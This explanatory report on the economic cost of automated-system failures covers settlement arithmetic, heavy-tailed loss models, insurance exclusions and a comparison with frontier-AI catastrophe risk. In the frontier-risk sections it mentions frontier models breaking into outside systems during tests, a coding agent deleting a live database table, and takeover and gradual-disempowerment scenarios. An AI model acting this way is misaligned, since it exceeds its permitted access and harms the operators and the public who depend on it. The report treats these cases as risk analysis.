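| $3 million, Los Angeles punitive damages | Jurors' wish to punish the companies |
| $567 million, New Mexico order | Mostly money for treatment services |
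| Up to $17.2 billion, states' settlement | Bargaining during a trial |

The August settlement includes $459 million for privacy complaints unrelated to addictive design. The conditional $5 billion is also a poor measure of harm, because the damage Meta had already done does not depend on whether TikTok later limits teenagers' use.

The total could also be too low, because it leaves out what individuals and school districts might recover in the thousands of lawsuits that continue. Bloomberg Intelligence has estimated that the school districts' claims could expose the companies to almost $400 billion in liability, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). This figure is a theoretical limit on what the companies might have to pay, not an estimate of harm. Florida's attorney general called the states' payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm,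 Orlando Weekly reported, but did not put a figure on that harm.

Dividing the settlement by the number of teenage users gives a sense of its size. Roughly 18 million people aged 13 to 17 live in the places it covers. About six in ten US teenagers use Instagram, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center, and some others use only Facebook, so 12 million users is a reasonable estimate. Leaving out the privacy complaints and legal costs:

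guaranteed: $11.66 billion ÷ 12 million = about $970 per user

maximum: $16.68 billion ÷ 12 million = $1,390 per user

These figures depend on which users are included. Over ten years, about three times as many people would be teenage users at some point, which would reduce the guaranteed amount to about $320 each. The money goes to the states, not directly to the users, and the states can spend it on crisis lines, after-school programmes and similar services.

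Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Newsday. As a share of one year's revenue, the full settlement comes to:

guaranteed: $12.19 billion ÷ $201 billion = 6.1%

maximum: $17.21 billion ÷ $201 billion = 8.6%

Each guaranteed instalment is about 0.6% of Meta's annual revenue, or about two days of revenue. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the total was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow".

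Kaley's $3 million in compensation is the closest of these sums to a direct valuation of harm. Multiplying it by the number of teenage users would greatly overstate the total harm, because most of them have not had an illness like hers, and people who believe an app has badly harmed them are much more likely to sue.

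## Attempts to calculate the cost of failures, 2024 to 2026

The parties negotiated the size of the Meta settlement, so it is a poor measure of the harm. Economists have more direct ways to estimate the cost of a failure, but each counts only some of the losses.

### Five ways to value a loss

Accounting losses are the easiest to find. Zillow, for example, reported its write-downs in its published accounts. Such figures cover only the company's own losses, and they leave out business it loses later because customers no longer trust it. They also include transfers, such as Zillow's overpayments to sellers.

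Share prices reflect expected future losses too. If shares in a $10 billion company fall 6% on the day it reveals a failure, while similar companies fall 1%, economists attribute the other 5%, or $500 million, to the failure. Knight Capital's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days, or roughly $750 million. This was well above its $460 million trading loss, presumably because investors also expected it to lose customers or go bankrupt. The method works only for listed companies, and only on days without other important news. It leaves out harm to anyone except shareholders, unless investors expect the company to pay for it.

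For deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from choices between money and small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department updates, sets it at $14.2 million for 2025. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is a guide to how much to spend on prevention, not a measure of a family's loss.

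The value of a statistical life was $10.5 million for 2018 and $10.9 million for 2019. At those values, the 346 deaths in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of those years come to about $3.7 billion. Boeing's two agreements with US prosecutors gave the families about a quarter of that, not counting private settlements.

Agencies can disagree about how much to value different people's lives. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its guidance to value a child's life at twice an adult's (Federal Register, 2026). The economist W. Kip Viscusi had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

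Researchers can use surveys to put a price on harms that have no market, such as the distress of a false fraud accusation. They ask what people would pay to avoid the harm, or how much money they would accept to put up with it. The two questions can produce very different answers, as they did when people were asked about Facebook. People with little money cannot offer much, so a survey of what benefit claimants would pay to avoid a false debt would probably undervalue their distress. People also cannot price a harm they don't know about, such as being passed over by a medical risk score.

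Insurance claims are more reliable in one way, since an insurer checks a loss before paying. But policies pay only for the part of a loss above a deductible and up to a limit, so claims records leave out the rest, an effect that *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) calls "clipping". Suppose three companies lose $500,000, $5 million and $500 million, and each has a policy with a $1 million deductible and a maximum payment of $10 million. The insurer pays nothing, $4 million and $10 million, so its records show only $14 million of the $505.5 million lost.

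Many losses never reach an insurer. The BIS cites an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, and says small and medium-sized companies are the most underinsured. Even the largest US companies, which buy much more insurance, were insured for only a small part of their estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

Adding the results of different methods can count the same loss several times. If a company loses $50 million, its insurer repays $20 million and its shares fall by $30 million, the total private loss is still $50 million.

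### Expected cost with a shared fault

To decide whether a system is worth using, its operator needs an average over good and bad years, compared with the alternative:

expected net cost = (exposure × failure rate × cost per failure) − (the same for the baseline)

Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong, while people doing the same work would get 0.15% wrong. If each error costs $200, the system's errors cost $20 million a year and human errors would cost $30 million. The expected net cost of using the system is therefore −$10 million a year, a saving.

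An additional fault that occurs once in 50 years, on average, and spoils 5% of that year's decisions would cost $1 billion (5 million decisions × $200), or $20 million a year spread over 50 years.

| Expected cost a year | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $20 million | $30 million |
| Shared fault | $20 million | none |
| Total | $40 million | $30 million |

The ranking has reversed, but the operator probably wouldn't know. With a 2% chance of a shared fault each year, a ten-year record has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing none, and the system then looks $10 million a year cheaper than people.

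The system is cheaper than people only if the shared fault occurs less than once in 100 years. An operator would need about 300 years without a fault to be 95% confident of that, so it has to rely on tests and the system's design instead. If the operator tries each update on 1% of decisions first, and always catches the fault there, a shared fault costs $10 million instead of $1 billion. The system then costs $20.2 million a year, clearly less than people cost.

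The example favors people because it leaves out the mistakes they make together. Dutch officials applied one harsh repayment rule to thousands of parents, and Michigan's investigators used the same faulty averaging as the software. A fair human baseline would include these shared errors.

The cost per error may also change when millions of errors occur at once. A phone line that can handle a hundred complaints a day will fail under a hundred thousand, as Michigan's did. But an agency can sometimes reverse a whole batch of decisions more cheaply than one at a time.

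### Losses that arrive together

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use to estimate expected losses on loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would then lose and by the amount owed. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. They also show that when many agents share a model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are.

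The same arithmetic applies to any group of systems with a shared component. Suppose an insurer covers companies that each lose an average of $1 million a year to software failures, with a standard deviation of $3 million. For N companies, the standard deviation of the total is:

$3 million × √(N + N × (N − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the companies' losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step.

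| Companies | Expected total | Standard deviation, correlation 0 | Standard deviation, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $30 million (30%) | $137 million (137%) |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $300 million (3%) | $13.4 billion (134%) |

A large insurer can predict its total payments to within a few percent if its customers' losses are unrelated, but if the losses are even modestly correlated, having a hundred times as many customers hardly improves the prediction. Correlation doesn't change the expected total, so a company that looks only at averages will miss this difference in predictability.

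In markets, correlation can raise the average cost as well. Suppose a fund's sale of $100 million of shares lowers the price by 0.1%, costing the fund about $100,000. If ten such funds sell together, the price falls by 1% and each loses about $1 million, so the total loss is 100 times as large. Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, derives the rule that the combined cost to the market of trading programs with correlated strategies grows with the square of their number. The result depends on the simplifying assumption that prices fall in proportion to the amount sold. In a real panic, when buyers withdraw, the cost could grow faster.

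### Heavy tails

In the example above, the operator at least knew how bad the shared fault could be. Real losses often have a heavy tail, which means that very large ones are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The usual model is a power law:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare if α is 2, ten times as rare if α is 1, and about five times as rare if α is 0.7.

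Suppose a system fails once a year and α is about 0.7. To keep the sums simple, a failure can have only four sizes.

| Cost of the failure | Chance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | $0.8 million |
| $10 million | 16% | $1.6 million |
| $100 million | 3.2% | $3.2 million |
| $1 billion | 0.8% | $8 million |

The average cost is $13.6 million, and more than half of it comes from failures that happen less than once a century. A ten-year record would therefore usually understate the average. About two-thirds of such records would contain no failure above $10 million, and the average in those records would be around $2.5 million, less than a fifth of the true figure. About 8% would include a $1 billion failure, which would raise the average to over $100 million.

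The average also depends heavily on the largest possible loss. If one in five of the $1 billion failures cost $10 billion instead, the average would rise from $13.6 million to $28 million. When α is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) acknowledges that the amount of money in the world is finite but defends such models because they often fit the data better. It warns that adding a limit to the model can produce varying or misleading results.

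The evidence suggests that exponents below 1 are common. Chen and Wang cite a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and staff mistakes. It estimated exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six were below 1, though only two were significantly so. For cyber losses, they cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 were mostly of the infinite-average kind, whatever the industry, and warned that this could make them uninsurable.

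Henderson and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar exponent. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that affected more than one company, and found over 150. Because claim amounts are capped, they measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

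They then estimated how often larger events would happen. Their benchmark was the largest event in the data, the 2023 theft of many organizations' files through the file-transfer program MOVEit, whose cost they put at $2 billion for this purpose.

| Size of event | Average wait | Standard deviation of the estimate | Cost divided by wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion a year |
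| $20 billion | 27.8 years | 40.2 years | $0.7 billion a year |
| $200 billion | 205.9 years | 621.0 years | $1.0 billion a year |

Henderson and colleagues argue that insurers could cope with a $200 billion loss every two centuries, because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than that. This is a fair point about whether the industry would survive, but losses are heavy-tailed, and the last column, calculated from their estimates, shows that the rarest events add the most to the yearly cost. The estimate for those events is extremely uncertain because it comes from only five years of claims.

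There are reasons to expect fewer huge losses than a power law predicts. Two other curves, in which very large events are rarer, fitted the claims about as well as the power law did. People also act to limit losses during a disaster. During the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that had not been hit switched off their computers to protect them. According to Actuarial Review, the researcher Tom Johansmeyer has argued that damage from cyber events is easier to reverse than damage from other disasters, which limits the possible loss.

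Most of these losses had little to do with automated decisions, so the exponents are only a rough guide to failures of decision systems. Knight's losses do fit the pattern, since its 2012 failure cost about 61 times as much as its testing error ten months earlier.

### What companies record and disclose

Better estimates would require companies to record their failures in a consistent way. Oxford Economics and HCLTech proposed a template for this in 2026, aimed at US financial firms. HCLTech lists five types of incident:

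- operational failures
- errors in decision support
- trading anomalies
- fraud and misuse
- compliance and privacy failures

For each incident, a firm would also record the cause, the direct and indirect costs, the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. Knight would record its failure as a trading anomaly caused by a technical problem, with the trading loss as the direct cost and lost customers as an indirect one. It would also note that the software followed fixed rules.

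The template is a sensible start, and separating direct from indirect costs would help explain why share prices fall by more than the reported loss. But Alfi and Cone acknowledge that they have not tested it with people in the industry, and it has not yet produced an estimate of total costs. It is also designed mainly to help institutions understand their own incidents, so a bank could fill it in correctly and still leave out what a wrongly rejected borrower paid for a loan elsewhere.

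Public disclosures are even less useful for calculating costs. Saeri and colleagues recorded whether large companies acknowledged any AI risks, and many did not. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Even companies in industries that experts judged "extremely vulnerable" to a risk usually did not mention it.

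Compulsory disclosure might improve this. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, compared with similar European companies, after they had to start reporting them. But emissions have a common unit, so investors could compare companies, which they can't do with statements that AI "may produce inaccurate results".

### How insurers have responded

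Insurers may have to pay for losses caused by AI under older policies whose prices did not account for them. Separately, one fault in an AI system may lead to many claims at once.

An older insurance policy can cover AI failures because it does not exclude them, which insurers call silent coverage. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says that cyber or property insurance might pay for business lost when a logistics platform fails.

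Some insurers have tried to close this gap with exclusions. In 2025 the US insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and breaches of fiduciary duty. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, followed with three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but nobody yet knew how many would.

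The wording of an exclusion affects whether it applies to non-frontier systems. Verisk's forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A rule-based system like Boeing's MCAS should fall outside this definition because it was not trained on data. A learned model that estimates house prices is harder to classify, since an insurer could argue that an estimate is a "response". Berkley's exclusion is much broader because it covers the use of AI in general.

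Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of companies, have objected to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague added that it would often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss, which is a good argument against broad exclusions. The lack of claims is a weaker argument, because when losses are heavy-tailed, insurers should expect a few quiet years even if the risk is large.

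Other insurers sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 14 such products and compared them with older policies and exclusions across 55 kinds of threat. The oldest, from the German company Munich Re, has covered losses from distribution shift since 2018. With such a policy, a lender whose model normally approves 3% of bad loans could claim for the extra losses if a recession raised the share to 5%. Two specialist companies, Armilla and AIUC, entered the market in 2025. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on insurers' public statements about their products, so their results don't show which claims insurers would pay.

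Leung and colleagues think the clearest new problem is that one failed model can lead to many claims, which insurers call accumulation. Suppose an insurer sells 2,000 policies for $50,000 each and collects $100 million a year. If half of its customers use the same vendor, and a fault at the vendor costs the insurer $1 million per customer, the insurer owes $1 billion, or ten years of premiums.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that accumulation from AI is low now, or manageable with exclusions, because most uses are narrow. It predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, offers insurers a framework with six families of AI event. But according to a CyberCube report covered by Artemis, most insurers still treat AI as something that makes existing losses larger, not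 as a separate class of risk.

Warnings became more frequent in 2026. In November the broker Aon said failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has made a similar point about flaws in widely used models (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). The Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Rees, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

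Brokers and modelling firms earn money by helping clients with such risks, so they have some reason to emphasize them. Jess Fung, who leads cyber analytics at the broker Guy Carpenter, was less alarmed, and told Actuarial Review that recent advances build on technology developed over more than 70 years. The CrowdStrike outage supports both sides, since a single supplier caused losses at many companies at once, although no learned model was involved.

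### Why operators spend too little on prevention

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $100 million and cost other people $400 million. For $2 million a year, it could install a control that halves the chance. The control would prevent an average of $2.5 million in losses a year (0.5% of $500 million), so it is worth having. But the company would save only $0.5 million of that, so installing the control would leave it $1.5 million a year worse off.

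Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion for firms whose systems can infect or disrupt one another. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage its failure could do to the rest of the system.

Liability, insurance and regulation can each change the company's decision, but they deal with different obstacles.

| Situation | What a failure costs the company | Its yearly saving from the control | Does the $2 million control pay? |
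|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Full liability | $500 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| One-fifth of outside losses reach court | $180 million | $0.9 million | No |
| Full liability, but assets of only $150 million | $150 million | $0.75 million | No |
| Full liability, with compulsory insurance | Higher premiums | $2.5 million | Yes |

Liability makes a firm bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. It works best when victims know who harmed them and can prove it, as after a plane crash, but poorly when they don't know that a program was involved or when a lawsuit costs more than they lost. In Michigan, only a small fraction of the people the agency wrongly accused shared in the settlement. Damages can also be too high. If a trading error moves $50 million from one investor to another and does no other harm, a firm that expected to pay the full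 $50 million might spend more on prevention than society gains from it.

Insurance can cover damage that a company cannot afford to pay for. If the law requires the company to insure against the full $500 million, a fair premium is at least $5 million a year without the control and $2.5 million with it, so the control pays for itself. This depends on the insurer being able to check that the control is effective. If the insurer charges every customer the same premium, an insured company has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Exclusions return the risk to the company, which may make it more careful, but if it causes damage anyway, it may go bankrupt without fully compensating its victims.

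Regulators can require the control directly, which helps most when many people each suffer a small harm or when nobody can trace the harm to one company. The market access rule, for example, required brokers to put automatic limits on their orders. But regulators have to know which controls work, and companies may comply only on paper, as Knight did.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the common risk in systems that share a model, and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their proof assumes that the harm is irreversible and that no review can stop it in time. These assumptions fit a fatal crash much better than a wrong benefit decision, after which an agency can refund the money. Monitoring would also have helped Knight, because its unwanted positions grew for 45 minutes.

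Limiting dependence does not necessarily reduce the average cost either. Suppose five independent vendors shared the 100 million decisions in the earlier example, and each had a fault once in 50 years that spoiled 5% of its own decisions. A fault would occur about every ten years and cost $200 million instead of $1 billion, so the average would still be $20 million a year. Splitting the market saves money only if one large failure does more damage than five small ones. That is likely for hospitals, which can send patients elsewhere when one system fails but not when all the systems fail together.

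## Comparison with the risks of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

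That March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that automated systems were already hurting people, and that the companies deploying them were to blame. In June the editors of *Nature* similarly objected to the attention given to the risk of extinction. Robodebt was one of many examples of existing harm, and Australia's royal commission published its findings on it five weeks after the extinction statement.

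The two sides were talking about harm on very different scales. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. No AI system has yet done harm on either of these scales, so the dispute is about how to divide money and political effort between documented harms and those that can only be predicted.

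### The case for present harms

Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Anyone can look up which rules were faulty, what would have prevented the errors and who was responsible. Spending on such a problem has fairly predictable results, but nobody can show that a particular research grant would prevent a future catastrophe.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction helps the companies that build frontier models by making their products sound powerful and drawing lawmakers' attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds most of them doubtful. Investment in AI did rise as the warnings multiplied, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, prompted both. Executives who lobby for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but they could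 do that without mentioning extinction.

The argument from predictable results is much stronger than the one about motives, because it would still hold if everyone who warned of extinction were sincere.

### The case for frontier risks

People who put frontier risks first can accept all of this evidence, because their argument is about how large a disaster could be and whether society could correct its mistakes afterward. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing rewrote the software. A disaster that killed most people, or left them permanently unable to control AI systems, would allow no such correction, so developers would have to prevent it without having seen a failure of the same kind.

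Chin distinguishes the risk that a model fails at its task from the risk that it succeeds at something people don't want. Knight Capital's router did harm because it was broken, whereas a frontier model could do harm by skilfully helping someone build a biological weapon or pursuing a goal its developers had not intended. Making systems more reliable does not reduce this second risk, and may increase it.

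Liability gives little protection against human extinction, since a company that caused it would never pay damages. The weak point of the comparison is that nobody can measure the probability of extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it needs an entirely new kind of government. They argue that researchers may invent methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into useful products, and organizations need even longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is Epic's sepsis model, which did much worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests.

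Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always makes companies neglect safety. Waymo, which has a strong safety record, leads the US robotaxi market, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents. They think the best policy is resilience, meaning that society should become better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of shocks. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because this would make everyone depend on those companies.

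This view fits the history of most non-frontier systems well, but slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Frontier models broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, and caution among hospitals and banks could not have prevented that. Existing institutions have also been slow to respond to failures. The Dutch tax office's model went into use in 2013, but the data protection regulator did not rule against the use of nationality data until 2020.

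### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether ordinary failures and existential risk are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

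In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose influence over institutions. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI takes over most of that work, institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if every system does what its owner wants. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present-day AI could make other existential risks worse.

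Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry about systems that cause errors and also weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. For example, if an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week and corrects each after ten weeks, about 10,000 errors are uncorrected at any time. If it then dismisses the staff who handle complaints, and corrections take 50 weeks, that number rises to about 50,000. A test of the software's error rate would show no change, because the software is as accurate as before.

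Something like this happened in Michigan, where the agency left most calls unanswered. There is much less evidence for the later steps. Courts, journalists and inquiries eventually stopped all three benefit schemes, and nobody has shown that failures in benefits, markets and social media are combining into something larger. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but do not estimate how common such failures are.

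Accumulation therefore seems a good reason to protect appeals and independent audits, which are worth having anyway, but it does not yet justify treating each ordinary failure as a step towards collapse.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

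The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which had worried them much more to begin with.

The experiments were large enough to detect even a fairly small distraction effect. If 900 people read one kind of headline and 900 read another, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.09 standard deviations.

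But participants read only a few headlines, and they could say they were worried about two things without giving anything up. By contrast, a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Some evidence suggests that concern about frontier models has crowded out other AI problems in institutions. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely because of concern about frontier models. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The EU has also postponed its rules for AI used in credit scoring and benefit decisions, but not those for the most powerful general-purpose models. It said this was mainly because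 technical standards were not ready, so the delay is only weak evidence that fear of extinction pushed other problems aside.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to compare many kinds of AI risk on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts who began the study in September 2025, 214 completed all three rounds by November.

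For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but harder to count, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once assuming that nobody adopted new safety measures, and again assuming that governments and companies adopted practical, cost-effective ones.

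| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Unreliable AI | 127 | – | 5% to 10% |

With practical measures, all 24 risks in the study stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%. Unreliable AI was not one of those five, so its range was 5% to 10%. It was also not among the five risks with the highest average severity. The experts therefore thought unreliable systems were less likely to cause a catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, but the difference between unreliable systems and misaligned goals could be very small once safety measures are in place.

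These categories apply to both frontier models and other systems. One participant's example of a misaligned goal was an AI coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, which might cost a small firm a few thousand dollars. Another expected many narrow systems with small misalignments, such as one that maximizes engagement, to do more damage by 2030 than a single superintelligence. The definition of dangerous capabilities also covers deliberate misuse and malfunction.

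Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth in the severity ratings by those who claimed expertise in it. The severity rating may be too low, because misplaced trust played a part in several of the best documented failures of older systems. But it may be right if overreliance mostly causes many moderate harms.

### Why the ratings are not frequencies

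Waymo's injury rate comes from counting crashes and dividing by miles, whereas the 21.5% is an average of opinions about something that has not happened. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated to real frequencies. One of them, Peter Slattery, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

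The experts in the study disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, and an average can hide such disagreement. For example, if nine experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and the tenth gives it 80%, the average is 9.8%, which none of them believes.

The threshold also covers losses of very different sizes. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the $100 billion that also counts as catastrophic. An expert who expected a very expensive year of cybercrime and one who expected an engineered pandemic could have given the same answer. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but deaths on that scale were only one of the outcomes the experts had in mind.

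The 24 figures also can't be combined into an overall probability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks overlap, and they did not ask for a combined figure.

People who study AI risk professionally may be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Neither group has a record on questions like this one, so it is unclear which to trust.

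The ratings also lack a baseline. According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm, not how much AI raised that likelihood. A reader of Slattery's post (2026) about the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asked how much the answers would differ if the survey had asked about harm from all causes. If they differed little, AI might have become part of existing dangers without increasing them much.

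For these reasons, the study is useful for learning what specialists want others to examine, but it is a poor source of numbers for a cost calculation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes too far in saying that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, because applying such a limit requires a probability based on more than opinion.

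### The break-even probability

Even without a trustworthy probability, one can ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be to matter as much as a known loss:

break-even probability = known loss ÷ cost of the catastrophe

A catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion has a larger expected cost than a $17 billion settlement, such as Meta's, if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.17%.

| Known loss | Amount | Break-even probability |
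|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $0.46 billion | 0.005% |
| CrowdStrike outage, large US companies | $5.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Meta's settlement with the states | $17 billion | 0.17% |
| Boeing's estimate for the 737 MAX grounding | $18.6 billion | 0.19% |

The amounts measure different things, and much of the money only changed hands, so the true costs to society could be much higher or lower. Each amount also covers only a single event. If ordinary failures cost society $20 billion every year, the break-even probability is 0.2% a year, or about 2% over a decade.

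These probabilities look low, and many AI experts would put the risk much higher. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion, while a 0.01% chance has an expected cost of $1 billion, less than the cost of the CrowdStrike outage. As with other heavy-tailed losses, most of the expected cost may come from events that nobody has observed.

The assumed size of the catastrophe matters just as much. At $14.2 million per life, $10 trillion corresponds to about 700,000 deaths. The death of all eight billion people would cost about $114,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall to about one in seven million. The calculation is no longer useful at that point, because nobody can tell a risk of one in seven million from one in seven billion.

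Counting future people makes the difference larger still, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, perhaps many times the present population. Some philosophers count those lives almost as much as present ones, while others think that nobody is harmed by never existing, and evidence about AI cannot settle that disagreement.

A larger expected cost is also not enough to decide where the next dollar should go. Suppose $1 billion spent on better testing and appeals would prevent 30% of a $17 billion loss, saving $5.1 billion. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has a larger expected cost, $100 billion. If the same $1 billion reduced that chance to 0.9%, it would save an expected $10 billion and be better spent on the catastrophe. If it reduced the chance only to 0.99%, it would save an expected $1 billion and be better spent on testing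 and appeals.

### Jones's estimate of justified spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to public spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $86,000. If the danger lies in the next 10 to 20 years, eliminating it would be worth 5% to 10% of income every year.

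No policy is likely to remove the risk completely, so Jones modeled spending that reduces only part of it. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, could be justified even if people place no value on future generations.

A simplified version shows what one has to believe. Spending 1% of income for ten years costs each person $8,600.

| Chance of death from AI over the decade | Value of removing it completely | Share of the risk that $8,600 must remove |
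|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 86% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | More than all of it |

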